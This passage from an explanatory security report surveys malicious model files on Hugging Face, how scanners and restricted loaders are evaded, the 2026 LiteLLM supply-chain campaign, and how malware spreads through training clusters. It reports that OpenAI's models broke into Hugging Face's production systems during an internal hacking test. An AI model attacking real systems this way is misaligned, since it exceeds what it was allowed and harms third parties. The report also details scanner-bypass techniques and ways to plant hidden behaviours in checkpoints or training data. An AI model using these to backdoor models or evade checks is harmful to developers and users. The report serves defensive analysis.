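| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | About 1 in 2,100 |

The searches used different methods and samples, so the rates don't show whether the problem is growing. Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other model hubs, and found nothing malicious.

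Most of the 41 models from the spring of 2026 look like tests. Ali and Case don't count tests separately, but they list the repositories' names, and at least 31 contain "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept. Many of the names also mention the scanner the uploader was trying to fool. One account published nine of the models. Thirty-five of the 41 had no recorded downloads when Ali and Case detected them, and the most downloaded, with 192, was labelled a proof of concept.

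Some of these uploads may come from researchers seeking bounties. The security company Protect AI runs a bounty program for flaws in model files and the scanners that check them, and paid Liu and colleagues $6,000 for their findings. These researchers have a reason to put a working example on Hugging Face, where a scanner will examine it.

All 41 models used pickle or a format that can contain it. Thirty started other programs or ran scripts, and 14 made outside connections or gave someone remote control; some did both. In 22 cases, the code ran while the model was loading. In the other 19, loading produced an object that ran the malicious code only when the program used it. Loading a model once without incident is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

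Ali and Case classify two of the 41 as real malware. The first was labelled as a version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it.

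The second was disguised as a small add-on for fine-tuning a model. It collected the computer's list of user accounts and its environment variables, which often include passwords, and sent both to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged this one, but the repository was still online in September 2026. It had no recorded downloads.

Even these two may have been experiments rather than criminal attacks, since one belonged to an account called LQCTestingSpace and the other was named `test-lora-weights`. A person who loaded either file could still have lost their passwords.

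Ali and Case had found two more cases of real malware by 19 August. One was disguised as a small language model called MiniLM. They detected it within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. That many downloads of an unknown model in so little time suggests that automated systems made most of them. The other, disguised as one of Meta's Llama models, searched the user's command history for credentials and opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face blocked access to it after Ali and Case reported it.

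Real malware is rare on Hugging Face. A search of 105,000 models found two cases, and the continued search found two more among 224,164. A team that picks well-known models is even less likely to encounter malware by chance, because the known cases were obscure uploads under borrowed names. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files in popular new repositories "unsafe", but they treated those files as benign when testing other scanners.

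The searches do miss some malicious models. On a sample of 10,000, Ali and Case also ran four other scanners and inspected by hand everything they flagged. This turned up eight malicious models, of which their own system had caught five. If it missed the same share everywhere, the true total for the spring would be:

41 × 8 ÷ 5 ≈ 66

Eight models are too few for a reliable estimate, and all the scanners may have missed others. Ali and Case ran every model on Linux, so they would have missed attacks that work only on Windows. They would also have missed code that waits for a certain date or input. A skilled attacker targeting one AI company would probably use such a condition, so these searches are a poor guide to targeted attacks.

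Counts of malicious models that include harmless tests are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks model users. Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 real and synthetic malicious models for their experiments. When Ali and Case ran them, 16 only printed text and four wrote harmless files, including one called `YOUAREHACKED.txt`. These 20 models still show that a model file could have run something worse.

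### When an account or the hub fails

Loading models only from known publishers protects against most of the malicious uploads above, but only if those publishers keep control of their accounts. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker who hijacks a trusted account could add malicious code to a popular model. Users would have little reason to suspect it, because the name, badge and download count would be genuine.

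An abandoned account can create the same problem without a break-in. Programs usually refer to a model by its account name and model name, such as `examplelab/summariser`. Suppose the lab closes and deletes its account. If the hub lets somebody else register `examplelab`, the new owner can upload a malicious model called `summariser`, and any program that still uses the old name will download it. If the program also sets `trust_remote_code=True`, the new owner's Python code will run the next time the program starts.

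Specifying the revision's hash protects against both problems. A program that asks for a particular revision of `examplelab/summariser` reports an error if the new owner's repository doesn't contain it. A company can also keep its own copies of the models it uses, as with a private mirror for packages. But Siddiq and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a stored copy can affect every program that loads it later, even if the original on the hub is clean.

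The hub's own systems are a single point of failure for all its publishers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported a break-in to part of the company's production systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its models had carried out the break-in during an internal test of their hacking ability, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications it hosts for users). According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it also found no unauthorised changes to its released code, container images or packages, and no sign that the intruders had written to its database from the servers it examined. The article adds that these findings don't rule out that the intruders were able to make such changes.

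Anyone who recorded a model's hash before the break-in can check whether the model has changed since, but new users have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation unless the publisher has signed the model.

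## Model scanners, restricted loaders and data-only formats

A valid signature on a model from an unknown publisher doesn't make the model safe to load, so users also need to limit what the file can do. A scanner can search the file for forbidden functions, or run it in isolation and record what it does. A restricted loader accepts only functions on an approved list. Formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

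Kellas and colleagues ran two scanners and two restricted loaders on the same 336 pickle models, 252 harmless and 84 malicious. One of the loaders, PickleBall, is their own. The table also includes safetensors for comparison, but they did not test it.

| Defence | What it lets a file do | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, a scanner with a list of forbidden functions | Call any function that is not on the list | 9 | 16 |
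| ModelTracer, a scanner that runs the model | Anything except a few kinds of suspicious action | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Call functions on one fixed list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall, a restricted loader with a separate list for each library | Call functions that the library's own models need | 0 | 51 |
| Safetensors | Supply numbers, with their names and sizes | Not tested | Not tested |

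The scanners accepted most harmless models but missed some malware. The restricted loaders blocked all the malware but also many useful models. The test may understate how much scanners miss, because 82 of the 84 malicious models came from earlier projects that had used scanners to find them. Malicious files that those scanners couldn't detect were unlikely to be included.

### Why a list of forbidden functions is never complete

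A scanner of this kind reads a pickle without running it, finds the functions the file would import, and compares their names with its list. PickleScan and ModelScan are two common open-source examples, and Hugging Face runs related scanners on uploaded models.

Suppose the list forbids Python's function for running system commands. A large library may contain a helper function that passes text to the forbidden function. A pickle can call the helper, and the scanner finds only the helper's harmless name in the file. The scanner's developers can add that name to the list, but other functions may call the helper, and programmers publish new ones every day. An attacker can also write one and upload it to PyPI. A complete list would have to cover every current and future package that a victim might have installed.

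Liu and colleagues built a tool called PickleCloak to count such functions in common software. It searches a library for functions that pass their input to a dangerous one, then uses a language model to write a working example and tests the result. They ran it on Python's standard library and the popular packages NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. It found 104 usable functions, and the researchers found 29 more by hand. Of the 133 functions, 68 could run any code an attacker chose, and most of the others could read or write files.

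They tried all 133 on four scanners. The best, an online service from Protect AI, missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all. Protect AI updated its service after the researchers reported some of their findings. But in a later test by Pradhan and colleagues, a newer version of PickleScan caught only 7 of 57 models that used functions from this research, and ModelScan caught none. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 57.

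A scanner also has to find the pickle inside the model file, which may be compressed or packed into an archive. Liu and colleagues tested four scanners on this by taking a command that each should recognise and hiding it in files for each of the 22 loading routes they had found. Files for 19 of the routes got past all four scanners. The Keras maintainers closed one of these routes in version 3.9.0, but the maintainers of TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, said a similar one was an intended feature.

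Scanners and loaders can also read the same file differently. Liu and colleagues found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that PyTorch would load normally, and seven worked against all four scanners they tested. An operator can reduce this risk by rejecting any file that the scanner can't read to the end. That won't help if the scanner finishes and reports a malicious file as safe. The Hacker News says this happened when the security company JFrog exploited flaws in PickleScan.

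Hugging Face's scanner uses a list of allowed functions and a list of forbidden ones. When a function is on neither list, the scanner shows its name and leaves the user to decide. Liu and colleagues doubt that this works, because users who see many warnings about harmless models may stop reading them. Even a careful user may not recognise a dangerous function by its name.

### Running the model and watching it

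A scanner can avoid the problem of unfamiliar function names by loading the model in isolation and recording the system calls made during loading. If an attacker uses a helper function with a harmless name to run a system command, the function still has to start another program, which the scanner can detect.

ModelTracer raises an alert if a model starts a program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious models, largely because it ignores ordinary reading and writing of files. It can barely distinguish a program that reads a password file from one that reads a configuration file.

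Recording more kinds of action would catch more malware but also cause more false alarms, because legitimate models read and write files too. Monitoring a model also works only if the malicious code runs during the test. Pradhan and colleagues made one of their sample attacks stay inactive inside a virtual machine, and ModelTracer missed it.

Running every model also takes more computing than reading the file, and it needs an isolated machine because the model's code may be malicious. A large company can reasonably do this once for each new model before letting staff use it. A clean result shows only that nothing suspicious happened during that run.

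### PyTorch's list of allowed functions

PyTorch's restricted loader replaces Python's unpickler with a version that checks each function name against a short list of allowed functions, most of which rebuild weights. If the file refers to any other function, loading stops with an error. PyTorch introduced the loader in late 2022 as an option, `weights_only=True`, and made it the default in version 2.6.

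The loader rejects every name that isn't on this list, so an attacker can't get around it simply by finding an unfamiliar function. But it also rejects harmless functions that a model needs. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle, and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model the loader would reject. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

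Just 36 missing functions, many of them from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library, caused all these failures. PyTorch could allow the harmless ones, but somebody would have to check each one and repeat the work as libraries change. Allowing a whole library would be unsafe, since Liu and colleagues found 34 functions in NumPy alone that an attacker could use.

How often the loader rejects a model depends heavily on the kind of model. When Pradhan and colleagues tried the loader on 3,000 popular text-generation models, it rejected only 54 (1.8%). A team that works only with language models can therefore leave the restriction on and rarely notice it. Libraries for tasks such as image recognition more often save whole Python objects, which need functions that are not on PyTorch's list.

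Users can add a function to the list, but they have to judge for themselves whether it is safe. Many turn the restriction off instead, and some libraries turn it off without the user's consent. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its normal loading function because its models would otherwise fail to load. One of its models, with more than a million downloads, also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. Kellas and colleagues had to read the library's source code to confirm that the model was harmless, which few users will do.

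NVIDIA's NeMo library also turns the restriction off. When Liu and colleagues reported two ways that NeMo could load a malicious pickle, NVIDIA fixed one and postponed a decision on the other for a year. NVIDIA accepted that the problem was real but said it couldn't be fixed "without rendering the application unusable". An operator who relies on PyTorch's default setting should therefore search the cluster's libraries for code that changes it.

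### Flaws in the restricted loader

The restricted loader reads untrusted files, so a flaw in the loader can expose the user even when its allowlist is sound. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious model run commands despite the restriction. It affected PyTorch up to version 2.5.1 and was fixed in version 2.6.0. OSV rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical.

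Before PyTorch 2.6, the restriction was off by default, so the flaw affected users who had turned it on to protect themselves. According to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, PyTorch's documentation had described loading models this way as safe.

Ji'an Zhou, who reported that flaw, found another in the same loader. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), published on 27 January, explains that a malicious checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory and might then run code. The loader didn't properly check whether the number of elements a file declared matched the data it contained, according to GCVE's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). The error resembles the parser error in the previous section, and an attacker exploiting it wouldn't need a dangerous function on the allowed list.

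PyTorch fixed the second flaw in version 2.10.0. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists exploitation as "none", but it was made only three days after publication. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in the bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable. Operators who install PyTorch from their Linux distribution should check the distribution's security notices as well as PyTorch's.

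These flaws are a reason to keep PyTorch up to date rather than go back to scanners. An attacker needs a specific programming error to defeat the restricted loader, and an update can remove it, whereas a list of forbidden functions fails if it omits a single function the attacker can use. PyTorch's developers still don't promise that loading an unknown model is safe. Their security policy, *SECURITY.md*, says that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code".

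### PickleBall's separate list for each library

PickleBall is designed to make restricted loading practical for models that PyTorch's list would reject. The user specifies which library the model belongs to and which class (type of object) the file should contain. PickleBall then analyzes the library's source code to determine which functions a genuine model of that class could need.

Suppose a library has a class called `Model`, which stores its weights in an object of another class, `Tensor`. When Python saves a `Tensor`, its `__reduce__` method names a function called `read_weights` to rebuild it. PickleBall would build its list like this:

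1. It starts with `Model`. This class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall allows a file to import `Model`, then looks at its subclasses and the objects it can contain. This leads to `Tensor`.
2. `Tensor` does have a `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall allows a file to import and call `read_weights`, and then examines the types of the function's arguments.
3. It stops when it has no new classes to examine.

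PickleBall produces a list of names that a model file may import and a shorter list of functions that it may call. A function that runs system commands would be on neither list, so a malicious file could not import or call it. PickleBall also stops a file from renaming an imported function to match an allowed one.

Python programs can add new kinds of data to an object while they run, so the source code may not show everything a model needs. When a file contains an unlisted import, PickleBall therefore substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder, so a model can still load when the missing item is, for example, an old training record that isn't needed to run it.

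Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on popular models from 16 libraries. They counted a harmless model as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output as with ordinary pickle. PickleBall succeeded with 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's loader. PickleBall also blocked all 84 malicious models.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. PyTorch's loader accepted every model from 12 of the 16 libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall's advantage came entirely from those four, where it loaded 46 of 95 models, so switching to it would not improve compatibility for users whose models come from the other 12. Of PickleBall's 51 failures overall, 44 involved two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO, whose saved models use inconsistent names for the same code. Better name matching might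 fix most of the failures.

PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and must repeat the analysis only when the library's code changes. It made loading 2.6% slower on average, with a median delay of 0.42 milliseconds. The comparison used the Python version of pickle, not the faster C version that programs normally use, so the slowdown could be larger in practice. Even then, it would matter little to a team that loads a model once and uses it for hours.

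Preparing libraries for PickleBall is a bigger obstacle. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing up to about 100 lines in each, because their analysis software couldn't read some newer Python features. Pradhan and colleagues did not test PickleBall because it needs the source code and class name for each library, and they considered providing these impractical for thousands of models. Library maintainers could remove much of this work by publishing a PickleBall list with each release.

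PickleBall's lists are also looser than necessary, allowing files to call 61 to 64 functions for each library when the models in the test used only 2 to 11. An attacker might be able to combine allowed functions to cause harm. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack, but they tested PickleBall only on malware that calls functions a model plainly doesn't need. Blocking all 84 malicious models therefore shows that PickleBall works against known methods, and its resistance to attacks designed to bypass it remains untested.

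### What ShadowPickle needs on the victim's machine

In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues published ShadowPickle, a set of three attacks that rely on code outside the pickle. In one, the malicious model calls a PyPI package that can run commands. In another, it calls a Python file that the attacker supplies with the model. In the third, it calls an altered copy of a standard Python module by the module's usual name, which many lists allow.

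The researchers added each attack to 1,000 popular text-generation models and ran the altered models through five open-source tools. They also tested 3,000 unaltered models to measure false alarms. Fickling, an analysis tool from the security company Trail of Bits, flags anything outside its list of allowed functions.

| Tool | PyPI package: detected, of 1,000 | File supplied with the model: detected, of 1,000 | Altered standard module: detected, of 1,000 | Unaltered models flagged, of 3,000 |
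|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

Pradhan and colleagues report a 63% evasion rate for the altered-module attack. This is an average over the five tools:

1 − (0 + 0 + 1,000 + 39 + 821) ÷ 5,000 ≈ 63%

Evasion rates varied widely between scanners. The attack got past PickleScan and ModelScan every time. It never got past Fickling, but Fickling also flagged 94% of the unaltered models, so its warnings are of little use. Without Fickling, the average evasion rate rises to about 79%. ModelTracer did best overall because it checks what the code does rather than which names it uses.

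The paper says the attacks evaded ten scanners and four model hubs, but the evidence is weaker for the hubs and the other five scanners. Those five scanners are part of Hugging Face's checks, and the researchers tested them with a few sample uploads. None flagged the altered-module attack, though one marked the PyPI and supplied-file attacks as suspicious. Of the other three hubs, OpenCSG has a scanner but didn't run it on the uploads, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models. The result therefore doesn't show that the attacks can evade scanning on these three hubs, because none of them scanned the files.

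PyTorch's restricted loader let through 961 of the 1,000 altered-module models. It stopped the other 39 only because of how those files happened to end, and after a small change it stopped none. But the attack works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's package, which replaces the genuine Python module. The researchers suggest an attacker could tell users to install the package in the model's installation instructions. They found 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face.

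An attacker who can get a malicious package onto the machine can usually run code without a model, as the LiteLLM attacks showed. The main advantage of ShadowPickle is concealment, because the commands can stay in the model file while the package contains only the means of running them. The loader works as intended, but it relies on a Python installation that the attacker has changed. Locking packages to reviewed versions and refusing to install whatever packages a model page lists as required would stop the attack earlier.

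A flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious model run commands more than a year before ShadowPickle. Pradhan and colleagues say that, as far as they know, ShadowPickle is the first attack to bypass the loader, but the earlier flaw makes this wrong as a general claim. ShadowPickle needs an altered module, which the earlier attack did not, but it doesn't depend on a programming error in the loader. The researchers tested it on PyTorch 2.9.1, which already had the fix for CVE-2025-32434.

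The researchers propose that the loader check whether each standard module comes from Python's own folder. In their test, this caught all 1,000 altered-module models with no extra false alarms. The check is sensible, although a malicious package that has already run might be able to interfere with it. The paper says the researchers would inform PyTorch, Hugging Face and Trail of Bits, but reports no response.

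### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file starts with a short description of its contents, followed by the weights. For each block of weights, the description gives its name, number type, dimensions, and start and end positions in the file.

For example, a block might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of numbers that take up two bytes each. Its size should be:

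4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

The loader can check that the start and end positions are that far apart and that both lie inside the file, then copy the numbers into memory. The names are only labels, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. An attacker can't add one without finding a flaw in the loader. The loader does so little that it is much easier to check than a pickle loader. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security reviewers have audited the format.

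GGUF, a 2023 format that many people use to run language models on their own computers, also stores weights without Python objects. SecurityBrief reports that Safetensors is now a project of the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch. Hugging Face still maintains Safetensors.

Safetensors can't save everything that pickle can. A library that stores a whole Python object, with its settings and methods, has to keep the settings in a separate file and include code to rebuild the object. Common libraries already do this for standard language models, but an engineer may have to write and test the code for an older or unusual model.

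### What conversion leaves unprotected

Converting a pickle model to safetensors requires loading the pickle first, so any malware in it can run on the computer doing the conversion. The safest way to load the pickle is with PyTorch's restricted loader, if the loader accepts the model. Otherwise, the operator should convert the model on an isolated machine with no credentials.

Hugging Face offers a service that converts pickle files to safetensors, so users don't have to load the pickle themselves. In February 2024, The Hacker News reported that researchers had found a way to compromise this service and hijack the models people submitted to it. An attacker who controls a converter can change the weights and still produce a valid safetensors file. The format prevents that file from running code when it loads, but nothing in the file would show that the model's behavior had changed. A user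 can guard against this by converting the original separately and comparing the weights, or by using a safetensors file that the model's publisher has signed.

The old pickle may also remain in the repository, as with Meta's Llama 3.1, and people who adapt a model sometimes add new ones. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle containing the training settings. A program that looks for safetensors first might still open one of these pickles later. The company can remove this risk with almost no effort by deleting the pickles from its own copy of the model, as long as nothing else needs them.

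Converting a model to safetensors copies its weights exactly, including any behaviour trained into them. The format doesn't cover the rest of the repository, so any custom Python code or configuration files still need checking. PyTorch's security policy recommends distributing weights and code separately, which makes it easier to review the code before anyone runs it.

An operator can enforce this separation in the company's private copy of a model hub. The copy could accept safetensors weights automatically, reject pickles, and hold back Python files and unfamiliar configuration settings until someone reviews them. Few Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, so most models would not need a code review. Researchers who want the newest models would probably wait most often, since new kinds of models are the most likely to need custom code.

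## How malicious code spreads from one machine through a cluster

A malicious package, container image or model file usually first runs in one process with the privileges of one job. To reach other machines, the attacker needs a credential that those machines accept or a file they will later load. Training jobs often have access to both, so the attacker may not need to exploit another software flaw.

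Several security companies have analysed the malware in the March 2026 LiteLLM releases. It stole credentials, tried to install itself on every server in the victim's Kubernetes cluster, and set up a service that could run more programs later.

### Collecting secrets

The malware first copied environment variables and network settings, according to StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems. It then searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that the environment variables could include keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

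The malware could also steal passwords that had never been on the infected machine. A cloud server can request temporary credentials from an internal address called the metadata service. The malware requested these credentials and used them to download every secret the server was allowed to read in Amazon's central secret-storage service. It then encrypted the stolen data so that only the attackers could read it, and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

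StepSecurity ran the malware on one of GitHub's build machines, where it contacted the metadata service and the attackers' server within seconds. StepSecurity says the test confirmed every stage of the attack, but the results it describes cover only the theft and the attempted upload. The evidence for what the malware does in a Kubernetes cluster comes from reading its code.

### From one container to every server

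According to ARMO, a Kubernetes security company, Kubernetes gives each container a service-account token unless the operator turns this off. The token is a credential for sending commands to the cluster, and the operator's settings determine which commands it allows.

If the March malware found a token, it tried to read the secrets of every team using the cluster. It also tried to start a new container on each server, with full privileges and access to the host's files. Each container would copy a backdoor to its host and register it as a background service called "System Telemetry Service". The malware didn't need a flaw that would let it escape from a container, because Kubernetes would start the privileged containers itself.

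About every 50 minutes, the service requested a web address from the attackers' server, then downloaded and ran the program at that address. StepSecurity says the service would restart after a reboot, so deleting the infected container would not remove it. The malware also installed the service on ordinary computers, where it didn't need administrator rights.

The attempt to spread would fail if the token lacked permission to create containers in the part of Kubernetes reserved for system software. Most training jobs don't need that permission, but ARMO says overly broad permissions are common in development clusters. None of these analyses gives the number of clusters where the malware spread this way.

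Even if a job's own token is harmless, an attacker who escapes the container may find a more powerful one on the same server. Many clusters run a maintenance container on every server, for example to manage networking. In an older study of Kubernetes platforms, Unit 42 found that these containers held credentials equivalent to an administrator's on half of the platforms. One cause was that Kubernetes had no built-in way to limit such a container's permissions to its own server, so some containers had permission to change every server in the cluster. Platforms have changed since, but operators should still check what each token on a training server can do.

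Attackers can use the same access to destroy a cluster. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a related script from 22 March that checked each victim's time zone and language settings. On Iranian systems, it started a container on every server to delete the host's files and force a restart. On other Kubernetes clusters, it installed a backdoor.

### Job schedulers, shared storage and image registries

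Many training clusters use Slurm, a job scheduler common in scientific computing, instead of Kubernetes. A process running under a researcher's account can often submit jobs in that researcher's name, and Slurm will start them on other servers. In Slurm's traditional setup, all the servers also share a secret key for confirming who sent a request. Ordinary users can't read the key, but an attacker with administrator rights on one server can use it to impersonate anyone in the cluster.

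Malicious code can spread less noticeably through shared storage. Suppose 200 servers load their Python packages from one shared folder. A malicious process that can write to the folder could add a startup file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8, and each server would run the file the next time it started Python. The attacker could also replace a checkpoint with a malicious pickle file, whose code would run on every server that loaded it. PyTorch's restricted loader would block most such files, unless the training program turns it off.

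An infected build machine can put malware in the company's container images. LiteLLM warned anyone who had built an image with an unpinned copy of its package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March. Such an image would still contain the malware after PyPI removed the package. If the build machine also holds a credential for overwriting other images in the registry, the attacker can infect images the company built safely.

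### One infected image and 1,000 servers

Suppose that a build machine installs a malicious package and includes it in the base image for a cluster of 1,000 servers. The operator restarts the servers with the new image in batches of 50, one batch every 15 minutes. The malware runs as soon as a server restarts, and the operator stops the rollout the moment somebody discovers it. If this happens t minutes after the first batch, the number of infected servers is:

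min(1,000, 50 × (⌊t ÷ 15⌋ + 1))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. LiteLLM says its malicious March releases were available for about 40 minutes. With the same delay, the malware would reach 50 × 3 = 150 servers. If the releases were available for 152 minutes, as PyPI reports, it would reach 50 × 11 = 550 servers.

In a staged rollout, the operator might restart 10 servers and wait 24 hours, then restart 100 more and wait another 24 hours. The other 890 would follow in batches of 50, at the original speed.

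| Time until discovery | Servers infected, continuous rollout | Servers infected, staged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes, LiteLLM's figure for March | 150 | 10 |
| 152 minutes, PyPI's figure for March | 550 | 10 |
| 12 hours | 1,000 | 10 |
| 36 hours | 1,000 | 110 |
| 5 days, as with torchtriton | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The table assumes that people discover the malware equally quickly in both cases, but fewer infected servers give them fewer chances to notice it. If each infected server has a 1% chance per hour of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance that 10 servers reveal the malware within 24 hours is:

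1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91%

With a 0.1% chance per hour, this falls to 21%. The first group should therefore run realistic jobs under close monitoring.

The March malware was unusually easy to notice because its startup file also ran when the malware itself started Python, so copies multiplied until some machines crashed. Better-written malware could easily have lasted longer. Trend Micro argues that without this bug the attackers would still be stealing secrets unnoticed, but that is probably too pessimistic, since a month later automated scanners quickly flagged the malicious Lightning releases.

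A staged rollout limits only spread through the image. If one of the first 10 servers has a token that can create privileged containers, the malware could reach all 1,000 servers within minutes. The attackers would also get any shared password those 10 servers could read. Staging therefore works well only if each server's credentials grant limited access.

### Spreading to other projects

Build machines often hold credentials for publishing software, and attackers can use those credentials to infect other projects. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy on March 19 to tools from the security company Checkmarx on March 23, LiteLLM on March 24 and Telnyx on March 27.

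By 20 March the attackers had automated part of this work. Their program checked which packages it could publish with each stolen token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It then released a new version of each package with the malware added, keeping the original description so that the package looked unchanged. According to Unit 42, the program infected 47 packages in under a minute.

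The PyTorch Lightning malware of April 2026 also spread itself. It searched for GitHub tokens and for credentials to Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Sonatype says it was designed to use the stolen tokens to publish infected versions of any project they gave access to. A researcher who imported the infected Lightning on a laptop could have infected an internal library, which colleagues might then have installed on the cluster. Sonatype does not say how many projects were infected this way.

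Suppose that each infected project exposes publishing tokens for r other projects on average, all of them new. After n rounds, the expected total is:

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

If r is 2, the malware reaches 63 projects after five rounds, but if r is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2. Waiting periods reduce r because fewer people install an infected version before somebody removes it. Limiting each token to one project also reduces r because a stolen token then exposes fewer new projects.

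In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the attackers ran workflows on temporary branches to steal two engineers' login tokens, then deleted the records minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). They published the malicious release 11 days later, so an alert about new workflows could have given LiteLLM time to stop them.

### Exposed organisations and breached organisations

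In August 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen credentials, analysed a 153 GB archive of files taken in the campaign. Its report, *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), counts 433,909 files and links 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Cisco. Those records make up 27% of the files. Many of the other files contain passwords and keys but nothing that identifies their owner, so some companies may be exposed without knowing it.

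CloudSEK, another security company, reported finding more than 2,500 organisations in about 434,000 files. Both companies appear to have analysed the same stolen material, because their file counts are nearly identical, although Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes CloudSEK's dataset as separate. Their totals therefore only weakly confirm each other. Better evidence comes from the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who told Help Net Security that he had confirmed with several affected organisations that the data was genuine.

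CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that it counted 434,000 captured files and uploads in the exposure, not separate software pipelines. The company's announcement gave the same figure as the number of pipelines (CloudSEK, 2026).

The archive's usual label, "the LiteLLM breach", is also misleading. According to SOCRadar, 95% of the affected organisations appeared in the data before the attackers published the malicious LiteLLM versions. Most of the exposure must therefore have come from the earlier attacks, which began with Trivy. If the 95% applies to 2,500 organisations, about 125 first appeared after the LiteLLM attack began.

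An organisation is exposed if the attackers copied one of its secrets. Showing that they breached it also requires evidence that they used a secret or changed something. CloudSEK says that being in the dataset does not prove a breach. The table combines The Hacker News' account with Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, which reconstructs how the attackers probably got in.

| Organisation | Confirmed by the organisation or an official investigator | Reported or claimed by others |
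|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Attackers entered an Amazon account through the Trivy attack and took about 91.7 GB of compressed data | The stolen keys probably gave them administrator access |
| Checkmarx | Attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files | |
| Mercor | Malicious LiteLLM versions affected it, and it contained unauthorised activity | Attackers took about 4 TB, including source code and contractors' personal data |
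| Telnyx | Attackers published two malicious versions of its Python package, but did not compromise its platform or customer data | They probably obtained credentials for its internal container registries |
| Cisco | | Attackers stole source code through a malicious copy of Trivy |
| S&P Global | | An extortion group says it took 250 GB |
| Guesty | | An extortion group says it took 700 GB |

Extortion groups have a reason to exaggerate, so their figures need independent confirmation. Hudson Rock found credentials from both S&P Global and Guesty in the archive, which makes a breach plausible but doesn't confirm the amounts.

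Mercor supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the attackers may have obtained some customers' datasets and information about those customers' secret projects. An AI company could therefore lose sensitive data through a supplier even if its own cluster never ran the malware.

None of these cases is confirmed to have spread through a training cluster. The October LiteLLM attack came closer. Help Net Security reports that the attackers took credentials from Kubernetes servers as well as build machines. They then checked whether the stolen Amazon accounts could use AI models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models at somebody else's expense.

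### Sabotaging a training run

An attacker who can overwrite a checkpoint can sabotage training without running any code on the training servers. A checkpoint usually contains the model's weights and the optimiser's state, a set of running averages that helps determine how much each weight changes at the next step. Large alterations would probably make the model's error jump, and staff would return to an earlier checkpoint. Smaller ones might only slow learning or weaken one skill. An attacker with enough computing power could also copy the checkpoint, train a hidden behaviour into it and put it back, although later training might weaken that behaviour.

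A malicious library can interfere at every step. When several GPUs train copies of one model on different data, each calculates a gradient, which shows how the weights should change. A library then averages the gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

If an altered library left out one in eight gradients, the job would waste an eighth of its gradient calculations. The model would still improve, and staff might blame the slower progress on the data or the settings. An altered data-loading library could insert text that teaches the model a hidden behaviour.

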